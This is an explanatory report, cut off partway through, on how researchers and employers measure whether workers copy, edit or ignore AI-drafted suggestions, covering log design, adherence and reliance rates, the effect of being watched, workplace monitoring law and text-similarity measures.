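# Measuring whether workers copy, edit or ignore AI suggestions, and what this shows about skill

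## What it means to follow an AI suggestion at work

Many programs used at work now draft part of the worker's output. A customer support agent gets a reply to send, a doctor gets a note or an answer to a patient, and a programmer gets the next few lines of code. The worker then decides whether to use the draft as it is, edit it or ignore it. Generative AI, software that produces new text or code from patterns in existing examples, has made these drafts fluent enough to use unedited. Employers and researchers want to know how often workers use them, how much workers change them, and whether the results are any better. The effect can depend on the worker's skill, because a draft can give a novice knowledge they lack, while an expert who accepts one may send something weaker than they would have written.

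Here, a "suggestion" is any text, code or advice that an AI assistant offers and that the worker may use, change or discard.

### One draft and four possible responses

A customer of Taobao, the Chinese company Alibaba's shopping platform, opens a chat to ask what has happened to an exchange request. The agent who answers is probably handling two or three chats at once. In a separate box on the agent's screen, an AI assistant writes two lines. One names the issue (the customer wants the status of an exchange) and the other proposes a next step, such as speeding the exchange up. The customer sees neither. The agent can send the suggestion with one click, copy it into the chat box and revise it, or disregard it and write a reply from scratch. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this set-up from a four-week experiment that Alibaba ran in early 2024. An agent returning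 from another chat may also type an answer without ever looking at the box.

Exposure means the suggestion appeared on the worker's screen, whether or not the worker read it. Verbatim use means the worker sent or kept the suggestion unchanged. Modified use means the worker changed the suggestion before sending or keeping it. Rejection means the worker saw the suggestion and used none of it. A suggestion the worker never looked at counts as unseen rather than rejected.

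In practice, studies tend not to separate workers who reject a suggestion from those who never read it. Ni and colleagues record whether an agent sent a suggestion unchanged and whether the agent copied and edited one. They count every other chat as one in which the agent disregarded the assistant. This puts an agent who read the draft and judged it poor in the same group as an agent who never looked at it.

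People can also accept a suggestion without reading it through. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written a short opinion piece about social media while an AI system offered them sentences. Two described reading the first few suggestions in full, coming to trust the system, and then accepting later ones without reading to the end. Verbatim use is therefore poor evidence that anybody read the text, let alone checked it. Another participant typed fast on purpose so that no suggestion would have time to appear, and so saw none.

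### Hard cases at the boundaries

If the agent reads the draft and retypes it word for word, a log that looks only for copying and clicks on "send suggestion" would miss it. Under the definitions above this is verbatim use, since the customer receives the suggestion unchanged. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), a study of support agents at a large American software firm, uses a measure that does catch this case. The company that built the assistant counts an agent as having followed a suggestion if the agent copies it directly or types in "highly similar content".

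That rule also has drawbacks. It groups lightly edited replies with exact copies, and it can count a coincidental match as a followed suggestion. For example, one suggestion in the study is "Happy to help you get this fixed asap", which a support agent might well type several times a day without an assistant.

Now suppose the draft reads "Your exchange has been approved". The agent checks the order, finds that this is false, and inserts the word "not". This is modified use, and the added word is good evidence that the agent was paying attention. A common way to measure editing is the retained share, the fraction of the suggestion's words or characters that survives in the final product. Here the retained share is 100% because all five words survive, even though the message now means the opposite of what the assistant proposed. A measure of word overlap would also score it as nearly a copy.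 Bhat and colleagues report a milder, real case. One writer, unsure that the positives outweighed the negatives, deleted "overall" from the suggested sentence "overall, social media is good for society". The deletion changed the claim but kept six of the seven words.

The boundary between modified use and rejection is the hardest to draw. Suppose the agent reads the proposal to speed up the exchange, then writes a new message that makes the same offer in their own words. This counts as modified use because the agent used the suggestion's main idea, and rejection means using none of the suggestion. The retained share would be close to zero, since the two texts may have almost no phrases in common. One of the writers whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed described this habit: "It's the same ideas, but just written differently."

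Some writers in that study went further and refused the suggestion outright, then wrote a counter-argument to it. This is rejection, because they took neither its words nor its view, but the suggestion still set the topic. It is useful to have a separate term, influence, for the difference a suggestion makes to the result, compared with what the worker would have produced without it. A rejected suggestion can have more influence than one the worker sends verbatim, which has none if the worker was about to write the same thing.

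Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, argue that no single number is enough, so they compare texts on wording, structure, meaning and sentiment. In their experiment, 47 people did two writing tasks about a short story, with an AI suggestion for at least one of them. Those who saw a complete AI answer wrote text that was closer to it. This result concerns only resemblance, and all the suggestions were accurate, so it doesn't show whether the writers were worse off.

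A worker may also follow only part of a draft. The Taobao agent might keep the line that names the problem and delete the line that proposes the solution. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people rely on language models at the level of a word, a sentence or a whole topic, and may accept one part of an answer while rejecting another. The Taobao message as a whole would be labelled modified use, but a researcher who cares about the quality of diagnoses would do better to label the two lines separately.

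### Access, use, adherence and over-reliance

People often run four things together when they say that a worker "relies on AI".

Access means only that the employer has made the tool available. Alibaba gave its assistant to 2,895 randomly chosen agents out of the 5,940 in the experiment, and 17.9% of those who got it never sent or edited a suggestion. Comparing agents with and without access therefore measures the effect of offering the tool, averaged over agents who used it and agents who didn't.

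Use means doing something with the tool, such as opening it, asking it a question or reading what it offers. A survey question such as "do you use AI in your job?" is about use in this sense. An agent who reads every draft to check her own diagnosis, but always writes her own reply, uses the tool all day without following any of its suggestions. Studies use these terms differently, which causes confusion. For example, Ni and colleagues define "usage rate" as the share of an agent's chats in which the agent sent a suggestion, edited or not, which is closer to the next item.

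Adherence means following the AI's suggestions. The adherence rate is the share of suggestions that the worker used, verbatim or modified, and it means little unless the study also states the denominator. Because adherence describes behaviour, researchers can in principle measure it from a good log without knowing whether the suggestions were any good.

Over-reliance is a judgement on the worker's behaviour. It means following a suggestion that is wrong, or worse than the worker's own answer would have been. Under-reliance means rejecting a suggestion that is right, or better than the worker's own answer. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice. They define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. They left out studies that recorded only how often people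 agreed with the AI or switched to its answer, because agreement alone doesn't show whether a person could tell good advice from bad.

The phrase "worse than the worker's own answer" goes a little beyond their definition, but office work needs it because few draft emails are simply correct or incorrect. It also means that whether accepting a suggestion counts as over-reliance depends on the worker. If a draft solves the customer's problem but explains it badly, a novice who would have got the problem wrong does well to send it, while an expert who would have solved it and explained it clearly over-relies by sending it. If both send the same drafts equally often, their adherence rates match, so the rates don't show this difference.

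There is a further gap between adherence and reliance of any kind. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* proposes to count only the cases in which the person and the AI disagree. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines the reliance level γ as

γ = Pr(a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H)

where a is the final choice, y^AI is the AI's recommendation and y^H is the person's own. In words, it is the probability that the person goes with the AI, given that the two differ. Where they agree, the quantity has no definition, since either source would have led to the same choice.

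Suppose an agent sees 100 drafts. In 50, the draft proposes what she would have done anyway, and she sends all 50. In the other 50, she follows the draft 10 times and does something else 40 times. Her adherence rate is 60 out of 100, or 60%, but her reliance level is 10 out of 50, or 20%. Whether those 10 were over-reliance depends on which answer was better each time, and researchers disagree about how to grade that. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) separates grading by how the advice turned out from grading by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person.

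Over-reliance is different from both trust and dependency. Trust is an attitude, while Ibrahim and colleagues treat over-reliance strictly as behaviour. An agent may have little trust in the assistant and still send its drafts because three customers are waiting. Dependency is a pattern over months in which a person hands over work they could do alone and may lose the ability to do it, so sending one bad draft on a busy afternoon is over-reliance but not dependency.

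### What a single rate cannot settle

The difficulty matters in practice when skilled workers do worse after an assistant arrives, as has happened in customer support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found small declines in quality among the most skilled agents, and Ni and colleagues found lower customer ratings for theirs. Throughout this report, "skilled" and "novice" refer to workers' performance or experience before the assistant arrived, but these two studies measure skill differently. The first ranks agents on an index of speed, problems solved and customer satisfaction, while the second uses customer ratings alone. All the agents in the second study had also been in the job for less than a year, so its top performers are the best-rated newcomers.

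Several things could explain why good workers get worse. They may be copying poor suggestions. They may be distracted by the repeated offers of text, even when they use none of it. Or they may be organising their work differently around the assistant, for example by starting more chats sooner and then leaving customers to wait. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say suggestions might distract top agents or lead them to take the easier option. Ni and colleagues favour the explanation that agents' routine across several chats is disrupted. del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, a review of research on AI and employment, object that the American study does not report copied and modified suggestions separately, so the decline might come from over-reliance or from a failure to adapt the drafts to what the agents already knew.

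Three skilled agents might each see 100 drafts and use 40. The first sends 40 drafts that are worse than the replies she would have written herself. The second picks 40 good ones, but reading the other 60 breaks his concentration. The third also picks 40 good ones, but uses the time saved at the start of each chat to take on new customers while existing ones wait. All three have an adherence rate of 40% and their quality falls, but only the first has over-relied on the drafts. She needs better drafts or more reason to check them. The second might do best with the drafts hidden until he asks for them. The third has a workload problem that changing the drafts won't fix.

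How often workers follow AI suggestions doesn't show whether they rely on them too much. An expert who follows one draft in ten may be following exactly the bad ones, while a worker who follows most drafts may be right to, because the drafts may be excellent. A study that reports only that workers had access to AI leaves out even this rate.

A researcher first has to decide what to record and what to divide by, and then distinguish copied, edited and ignored suggestions in the text itself. The next steps are to estimate what the worker would have written without the suggestion, and then how much work and checking went into the reply. With those measures, researchers can interpret the usage figures that hospitals and software companies publish, judge whether following a suggestion was right, and estimate how following suggestions affects performance. They need all of this before they can usefully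 compare skilled and novice support agents or ask whether copying builds or erodes skill over time. The last question is how much adherence measurements can establish at all.

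## Deciding what to record and what to divide by

An adherence rate is a fraction, so a firm needs records for both the numerator and the denominator. If an agent uses 40 of 100 drafts and the software saves a row of data only when she clicks on one, the firm will have no record of the other 60. The log has to hold one row for every suggestion the assistant produced, whatever the agent did with it.

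### The minimum log

The table lists the fields each row needs, with invented entries for a customer asking about an exchange.

| Field | Example | What the firm loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the suggestion | "I can speed up your exchange." | Any way to compare the draft with the reply, or to judge later whether the draft was right |
| Version of the assistant | Model and settings in use that day | The ability to tell a change in the assistant from a change in the workers |
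| Time it appeared | 3 March, 10:04:12 | The order of events, including whether the agent had already replied |
| Whether it was on screen | Yes, for 19 seconds | The difference between a rejected suggestion and an unseen one |
| Action taken | One-click send, copy into the editor, dismiss, or none | Direct evidence that the agent handled the draft at all |
| Final text | "I've asked the warehouse to speed up your exchange." | The difference between verbatim and modified use |
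| Conversation identifier | Chat 5512 | Any rate per conversation |
| Worker identifier | Agent 17 | Any rate per worker |
| Skill beforehand | Average customer rating before the assistant arrived | Any fair comparison of skilled and novice workers |

The record needs both the action and the final text because each can mislead alone. If an agent copies a draft into the editor, then deletes every word and writes her own reply, the action alone makes this look like modified use. A reply that matches the draft by coincidence looks like verbatim use when only the final text is recorded.

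Software can record how long a draft was in an open window. This doesn't prove that anyone read it, but the firm can at least exclude drafts that appeared after the agent had replied or while she had another customer's chat open.

Dates should be recorded because workers' habits change. Over the four weeks of Alibaba's experiment, Ni and colleagues found that verbatim use rose steadily while modified use stayed about level. They think the overall growth is consistent with agents becoming familiar with the tool. If Alibaba had also upgraded the model in the third week, the researchers would have needed the version field to separate the effect of familiarity from that of better drafts.

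The measure of skill has to come from before the assistant arrived. Suppose a firm ranks its agents by this month's customer ratings, and some weak newcomers have reached the top group by sending the assistant's good drafts. The firm will find that its "skilled" agents follow many suggestions, but some of them are in that group only because they followed suggestions. Ni and colleagues avoid this problem by using ratings from before the experiment. A firm that has already given the assistant to everyone may be able to recover old ratings, if it can still match them to the right people.

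### One log, several rates

Suppose three agents handle 100 conversations in a day. Ana is new and slow, Bo has some experience, and Carla is the fastest on the team. The assistant produces at least one suggestion in most conversations, and often several. A suggestion counts as "used" here whether the agent copies it verbatim or edits it.

| | Ana | Bo | Carla | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
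| Conversations in which the assistant offered a suggestion | 16 | 24 | 40 | 80 |
| Conversations in which the agent used a suggestion | 14 | 9 | 4 | 27 |
| Suggestions offered | 40 | 60 | 100 | 200 |
| Suggestions used | 24 | 12 | 4 | 40 |

The adherence rate per suggestion is 40 out of 200, or 20%. The rate per conversation is 27%, since the agents used a suggestion in 27 out of 100 conversations. Leaving out the 20 conversations in which the assistant offered nothing raises it to 27 out of 80, or about 34%. The rate per worker is 36%, the average of each agent's own share of conversations (70% for Ana, 30% for Bo and 8% for Carla). A firm that wanted a high number could also report that 100% of its agents use the assistant, since each used it at least once.

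The on-screen field gives another rate. If 40 of the 200 suggestions never reached an agent's screen, the rate per suggestion shown is 40 out of 160, or 25%.

The rate per suggestion is lower than the rate per conversation because a conversation counts if the agent uses any suggestion in it. Both rates therefore depend on how many suggestions the assistant makes. If a new version offered five alternative wordings of every reply, and the agent could send only one, the rate per suggestion could not exceed 20%, however good the wordings were. The rate per conversation might well rise, because agents would have more to choose from. Published figures for doctors' drafts depend on similar choices about how to calculate the rate.

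The gap between 27% and 36% has a different cause. Both figures describe the share of conversations in which an agent used a suggestion, but the first gives every conversation equal weight and the second gives every agent equal weight. Carla handles half the conversations and rarely uses the assistant, so she pulls the first figure down. In general, if agent i handles nᵢ conversations and uses suggestions in a share rᵢ of them, then

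rate over all conversations = mean of r + cov(n, r) / mean of n

where cov(n, r) is the covariance, which is negative when busier agents use the assistant less. In this log it is −300 and the mean number of conversations is 33.3, so the formula gives 36 − 9 = 27%. The two rates agree only if use of the assistant is unrelated to workload. At Alibaba they disagreed in the same direction as here, with 28.7% when Ni and colleagues averaged over agents' working days and 21.5% when they averaged over chats.

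A rate over all conversations can also change when no agent's behaviour does. If Carla handles 100 conversations next week and still uses suggestions in 8% of them, the overall rate drops from 27% to about 21%, while the average over agents stays at 36%. A manager who sees only the overall rate might wrongly conclude that agents had become less willing to use the assistant.

Which rate to use depends on the question. A firm should count conversations to learn how many customers received text that began as an AI draft. It should average over agents to learn how its agents use drafts, and print the individual figures beside the average, since 36% describes neither Ana nor Carla. It should count suggestions that appeared on screen to learn how often a draft is good enough to use. Comparing skilled and novice workers takes extra care because fast workers handle more conversations, and so dominate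 any figure that weights conversations equally.

### When workers know that someone is watching

A log can also change the behaviour it records. Almog (2026) tested this in *Barriers to AI Adoption* with 450 US freelancers hired in July 2025 through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. The job paid $10 and took about half an hour. In each of 50 rounds, workers chose one of 16 labels, such as "bear" or "oven", for a blurred picture, and then saw the AI's recommendation. If it differed from their choice, they could keep their answer or switch. Almog told them, truthfully, that the AI was right 85% of the time.

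The workers also knew that a human resources specialist would score them and that 30% of them would get an offer to return at double pay. A random third learned that the specialist would see only how many of their final answers were correct. The others learned that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Everyone heard that the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate the worker would be in another session of the same task with the same AI, so in principle nobody had a reason to turn down good advice.

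Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of rounds when their reliance stayed private and in 26.2% when they knew the specialist would see it, a relative fall of about 14%. The denominator matters here too, because in roughly half the rounds the AI agreed with the worker and there was nothing to switch to. When the two disagreed, the private group switched 64% of the time, and visibility cut that by 8 percentage points. This second measure is the reliance level γ defined earlier, which Almog can calculate because his log includes the answer each worker gave before seeing the AI's.

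Accuracy also fell, from 79.1% to 76.4%. Almog's data contain 22,398 picture-labelling decisions, but 50 decisions by one person are not independent of each other, so he calculates the uncertainty by worker. Both falls remain significant at the 1% level.

The evidence suggests that the watched workers did not become better at rejecting the AI's mistakes. When they switched, they were right no more often than the private group, and when they kept their own answer they were right less often. They spent about two seconds longer on their first choice without improving it. Almog also cancelled 14% of the switches in the private group's results at random. This reduced the group's gain from the AI from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points of accuracy, almost the same as the watched workers' 20.3. Being watched therefore had about the same effect on accuracy as ignoring some of the AI's advice at random.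 No worker was more accurate alone than the AI, so most of the switches the watched workers didn't make were probably under-reliance.

Almog explains the result with a cutoff. Let p be the worker's confidence in her own answer and κ the probability that the AI is right. To get the most answers right, she should switch to the AI's answer whenever p is below κ. If she expects the evaluator to mark her down for switching, she will switch only when p is below κ − λ, where λ is the expected penalty in units of accuracy. When p is between the two cutoffs, she keeps her own answer even though the AI's is more likely to be right.

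Workers did penalize each other for relying on AI. Almog had 93 returning workers rate other workers' profiles, and paid them partly based on the accuracy of the worker they were matched with. Even though these raters had themselves worked under the threat of having their reliance judged, they marked others down for it. Each extra percentage point of reliance lowered a profile's score by 0.36 points out of 100, while each extra percentage point of accuracy raised it by about one point. In the model, a worker who expected a reliance penalty that large would switch to an 85%-accurate AI's recommendation only when her confidence in her own answer was below 49%.

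### How far the finding extends

The effect was similar for men and women, for white and minority workers, and across levels of education. It was also similar for workers with long and short histories on Upwork, measured by earnings or completed jobs. This is only partial evidence about novices, though, because Almog hired nobody without earlier experience on the platform. He also told half of the watched workers that the specialist knew about their strong track record, which he expected to calm them, but it made no difference.

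An earlier online experiment supports the main result but not the claim that it holds equally for everyone. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, gave the same kind of task to 220 people, who had to agree beforehand to a short video call with him at the end. Half knew that he would use the call to compare their AI use with the average. Their pay did not depend on this comparison, but they switched in 4.5 percentage points fewer rounds than the others, from a base of 44%, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower. In this sample the effect came from minority participants, and white participants showed no response. The field experiment had twice as many people and found no such split, so the difference between groups may have been due to chance.

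Labelling pictures for half an hour is very different from answering customers for a year. Almog thinks his estimate is probably too low for ordinary workplaces, where managers judge people on vaguer grounds than accuracy at one task. That seems plausible, but his experiments can't rule out that people who are watched every day get used to being watched.

### Showing adherence figures to managers

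A firm that starts showing managers each agent's adherence rate should expect the rate to change even if the drafts stay the same. Whether it rises or falls depends on what agents think their manager wants to see. If they fear looking lazy or unsure of themselves, they will turn down useful drafts, as Almog's workers did. If the firm sets a target for using the assistant, Almog's model predicts that workers will accept suggestions that are worse than their own answers. Accuracy falls in both cases. Almog tested only the first in his experiment, but the second is a realistic worry for any firm that counts AI use in performance reviews.

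Unlike the picture labellers, support agents can read a draft and retype it in slightly different words. The dashboard then shows less use, even though the draft influenced the reply just as much. A falling rate might therefore mean that agents have become more careful, are ignoring good advice, or have learned to hide their use of the drafts.

The simplest precaution is to keep individual figures from the people who decide pay and promotion, and to tell workers this. A firm that wants to know how its dashboard affects workers could first show the figures only to the managers of randomly chosen teams, then compare those teams with the rest on quality of work as well as adherence rates. Researchers face the same problem on a smaller scale, since agents who believe their employer will read the study's data may use fewer drafts than usual.

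### Consent, privacy and the law

Almog planned to state in his workers' public feedback whether they had used the AI more or less than average. His university's ethics committee worried that this could harm them, so he asked the watched workers whether they wanted it included. About 30% asked him to remove it, and he left it out for everyone.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in *Data protection and monitoring workers* that consent is rarely a valid basis for monitoring staff, because workers are likely to feel that they have no choice. The most flexible alternative is "legitimate interests". An employer relying on this basis should be able to name a legitimate purpose and show that the monitoring is necessary for that purpose and that workers' rights don't outweigh it.

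The necessity test affects how much to log. The minimum log includes the draft, the action and the final text, but not every keystroke. The ICO lists keystroke monitoring as an example of processing that can be high-risk, along with monitoring that can cost workers money, such as performance management. An employer must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks and how to reduce them, before starting any monitoring that is likely to be high-risk. The ICO's *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers* classes keystroke records as behavioural biometric data when a person's typing rhythm could identify them. It also tells employers to choose a less intrusive method if one would serve the purpose, and suggests aggregated reports that identify no individual. Parliament has changed data protection law since the ICO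 announced the guidance in 2023, and the ICO is reviewing the guidance, so employers should check the current version.

Why a firm collects data matters as much as how much it collects. The ICO gives the example of an employer that collects network data to see how many desks it needs. The employer can't then use that data to manage performance without finding a new lawful basis and justifying the new use. By the same reasoning, a firm that tells agents it is logging drafts to improve the assistant can't quietly use the log to rank them.

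Workers must know what the employer collects and why, and they can ask for a copy of their own data. The employer should also let them see and challenge the results. This helps protect them when the measure is as rough as an adherence rate. For example, an agent could point out that half the drafts she was recorded as rejecting appeared after she had replied. If the employer relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis, workers can also object to the monitoring, although the employer may refuse if it has compelling grounds. The log also holds other people's information, such as a customer's complaint or a patient's symptoms, in both the draft and the final text. Health data needs extra protection.

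The European Union's AI Act adds duties when an AI system does the monitoring. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm summarising the European Commission's draft guidelines, reports that AI intended to monitor or evaluate performance at work counts as high-risk, while routine tools with little impact can fall outside the category. An assistant that only drafts replies would probably not count as high-risk, but a second AI system that reads the log and scores the agents probably would.

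The European Commission's *Article 26* requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. Employers must also assign competent people to oversee the system, and must keep the logs it generates for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. These duties do not apply until 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended the AI Act. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already covers any log that identifies a worker, whether or not an AI system reads it.

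## Telling copied, edited and ignored suggestions apart in the text

When a log holds both the suggestion and the final text, researchers can compare the two to sort replies by whether the worker copied the suggestion, edited it or didn't use it. They usually clean both texts, align the words they share, score the overlap, choose cut-offs that divide the scores into groups, and check a sample by hand. To tell whether an unused suggestion was rejected or never seen, they also need the log's record of what was on screen.

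### Cleaning and lining up the texts

Cleaning the texts before comparing them removes differences that nobody would call an edit. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) compared 108 reports drafted by an AI assistant with the reports that security analysts at a large university filed. They first removed formatting marks, collapsed extra spaces and put everything in lower case. Reports that analysts had copied verbatim still had a median similarity of 99.6% to the drafts. Some analysts had left out the assistant's opening remark that it was about to write the report, or had added captions to screenshots.

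The cleaning step also has to convert numbers to one form. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) prints an exchange from a Dutch hospital in which the AI draft has "three weeks" and the doctor's reply has "3 weeks". Without this conversion, a program counts these as different words. Cleaning can also remove words that matter, because many text-processing tools can drop very common words, and their lists often include "not".

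The researcher then has to pair each reply with the right suggestion. If the assistant produced several drafts, it makes sense to compare the reply with every draft that appeared before the worker replied, and keep the closest match. Alignment finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them.

### Four measures of overlap

Suppose an AI assistant drafts this answer to a patient: "You can take ibuprofen for the pain until your appointment." One doctor sends it unchanged. A second changes it to "You can take ibuprofen for the pain, but only for three days." A third, without looking at the draft, writes "Paracetamol is safer for you, so try that for the pain first."

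Word-level edit distance is the smallest number of words that someone would have to insert, delete or swap to turn the suggestion into the reply. A program works it out by filling in a grid. If D(i, j) is the distance between the first i words of the suggestion and the first j words of the reply, then

D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

where c is 0 if the two words match and 1 if they don't. The grid starts from D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. The three options stand for deleting a word, inserting one, and keeping or swapping one. The second doctor kept seven words, swapped three and added two, so the distance is 5. Dividing by the length of the longer text and subtracting from one gives a similarity of 1 − 5/12, or 0.58.

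Jaccard overlap ignores word order and counts each different word once:

J = (different words in both texts) / (different words in either text)

The second doctor's reply and the suggestion have 7 words in common out of 14, so J is 0.50.

The retained share, introduced earlier, can be written as a formula:

retained share = (words of the suggestion that survive, in order) / (words in the suggestion)

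Here it is 7 out of 10, or 70%.

Embedding similarity tries to compare meaning. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, an embedding, and gives similar lists to texts about similar things. The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a model embedded the suggestion as (3, 4), the edited reply as (4, 3) and the independent reply as (5, 0). All three vectors have length 5, so each cosine is the dot product divided by 25. The cosine with the suggestion would be 24/25 = 0.96 for the edited reply and 15/25 = 0.60 for the independent reply.

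| Reply | Edit similarity | Jaccard overlap | Retained share | Embedding similarity (invented vectors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Edited | 0.58 | 0.50 | 70% | 0.96 |
| Independent | 0.17 | 0.24 | 40% | 0.60 |

All four measures rank the replies correctly. The distances between replies differ by measure, so a cut-off that suits one measure won't suit another.

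### Where the measures fail

The third doctor never read the draft, yet her reply "retains" 40% of it, because "you", "for", "the" and "pain" occur in both texts in that order. The same problem affects longer documents. Banstola and colleagues found a median similarity of 51% for reports that analysts had written from scratch, since any report on the same incident has to repeat the same addresses and computer names. In customer support, greetings and sign-offs also raise similarity. Researchers can remove standard phrases before comparing texts, but they need a comparison with people who never saw the draft to know how much similarity would have arisen anyway.

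A long reply can contain the whole suggestion and still score low on similarity. If a doctor pastes in the ten-word draft and adds 50 new words, the retained share is 100%, but edit similarity and Jaccard overlap both fall to about 0.17. The independent reply has the same edit similarity. Reporting overlap as a share of both the suggestion and the reply (here 10 words out of 60) solves this problem.

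The measure Banstola and colleagues chose has the opposite weakness. It compares the two texts as sets of words, and its formula gives 100% whenever every word of one text also occurs in the other. An analyst can therefore delete half a draft without lowering the score. Analysts deleted the AI's advice more often than anything else, removing the recommended action in 34 of the 108 tickets (the security team's name for its cases). Median similarity was 94.2% in those tickets and 97.2% in the rest, so the score differs little between accepted and deleted recommendations.

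The retained share and other measures that count words are poor at detecting paraphrase. A doctor might rewrite the ibuprofen draft as "Ibuprofen is fine for now, and I will see you Friday." The advice is the same, but the retained share is only 20%, half that of the reply recommending a different drug.

These measures fail most dangerously when a small edit reverses the message, as the added "not" did in the earlier exchange example. Suppose the doctor notices that the patient has a stomach ulcer and changes "you can take ibuprofen" to "you cannot take ibuprofen". Only one word in ten is different, so edit similarity is 0.90, Jaccard overlap is 0.82 and the retained share is 90%. By all three measures, the doctor who rejected the advice stayed closer to the draft than the doctor who accepted it and added a time limit.

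Embeddings often fail to distinguish a paraphrase from a negation. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models scored the negation as closer to the original than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally. One model gave the paraphrase a similarity score of 0.82 and the negation 0.94. The headline is an unfavourable example, but even across the sentence pairs that people had rated most alike, the paraphrase scored higher than the negation only 77% of the time.

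Adding a "not" to a long text probably changes its similarity score even less, because the word is a smaller part of the whole. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about research grants lowered the similarity to 0.96, while negating the sentence left it at 0.98.

A simple safeguard is to search separately for changes from the draft in negations, numbers, doses and names, and to have a person read every reply with such a change.

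### How the cut-offs decide the result

Banstola and colleagues report their scores in bands divided at 95% and 75%. Two of the researchers also read every ticket and recorded whether the analyst had used the draft's text verbatim, in part or not at all. Readers can use their counts to see how different cut-offs would classify the same 108 reports.

| How the reports are sorted | Verbatim use | Modified use | No use |
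|---|---|---|---|
| Reading by hand | 35 (32%) | 63 (58%) | 10 (9%) |
| Cut-offs at 95% and 75% | 59 (55%) | 21 (19%) | 28 (26%) |
| Cut-offs at 90% and 75% | 69 (64%) | 11 (10%) | 28 (26%) |

Lowering the upper cut-off by five points nearly halves the share of modified use, but the difference between the scores and the hand labels is larger. Modified use is the most common result when people read the reports and the least common under either pair of cut-offs, partly because 25 of the 63 edited reports scored 95% or more. Banstola and colleagues conclude that analysts seldom edit drafts and mostly take them whole or start again. That conclusion fits the scores better than the hand labels, which show that analysts changed the draft in more than half of the tickets.

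*Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025) used the same two cut-offs to compare chatbot drafts with the final versions that 36 writers submitted. It found minor or no edits in 58% of cases, moderate edits in 16% and major rewrites in 25%. The close match with the security analysts' 55%, 19% and 26% is not evidence that the two groups edit alike, because the survey used a different algorithm, which it says tends to inflate scores.

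Text length also matters, because a 95% cut-off allows ten changed words in a 200-word report but none in a ten-word reply. If a researcher applied the 0.95 and 0.75 cut-offs to the edit similarities of the ibuprofen replies, the second doctor's edited reply, at 0.58, would count as independent.

Two measures can also put the same reply in different groups. At the Dutch hospital, doctors started from the AI draft in 529 of 919 replies. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues used a word-matching score, BLEU-1, to find replies in which the doctor had removed almost all of the draft. Of the 529 replies, 302 scored below their cut-off of 0.1, which they describe as less than a 10% match. But on another word-matching score, ROUGE-1, the same 302 replies had a median of 0.58, compared with 0.16 for replies that doctors started from scratch.

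In principle, both scores count the same matching words, but one divides by the length of the draft and the other by the length of the reply. The typical draft in this group had 50 words and the typical reply 37, which is too small a difference to explain such a large gap between the scores, so the software may have applied a further penalty. Many of the 302 replies probably kept much of the draft, so it would be unsafe to treat the draft as discarded in every case.

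The share of suggestions counted as kept also depends on when researchers compare the texts, as well as on how much editing they allow. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) tracked suggestions that about 2,000 programmers had accepted from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. On average, 64% of a programmer's accepted suggestions were unchanged after 30 seconds and 46% after ten minutes. Under a looser rule, which allowed an edit distance of up to 33%, the figures were 86% and 76%.

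Researchers can also use software to record each edit instead of comparing finished texts. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, had 48 people write cover letters with an AI assistant. They added up the characters each writer deleted in the first 20 edits after accepting a suggestion, and divided the total by the number of characters in all the accepted suggestions. This measure captures immediate corrections but misses added words and later changes. It can also include deletions of the writer's own text.

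### Tracing word sequences to their source

A chatbot user may ask for several drafts, take a sentence from each, and have written some of the words before the chatbot did, so comparing the final text with any single draft doesn't work well. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, instead trace short runs of words back to whoever wrote them first.

Two hundred people recruited online each wrote a short story of 250 to 350 words, and another 400 each wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. A random half of each group could use a chatbot. Half the writers, some with the chatbot and some without, were told that their bonus depended on originality, and the other half that it depended on technical quality.

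The adoption score starts by cutting the final text into every possible run of n consecutive words. For each run, a program searches everything the chatbot wrote in the session. If the run isn't there, it belongs to the writer. If it is, the program finds the chatbot's earliest use of it and checks the prompt that produced that answer. A run that was already in the prompt also belongs to the writer, because the chatbot was only repeating it. The score is then

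A = (runs attributable to the AI) / (all runs in the final text)

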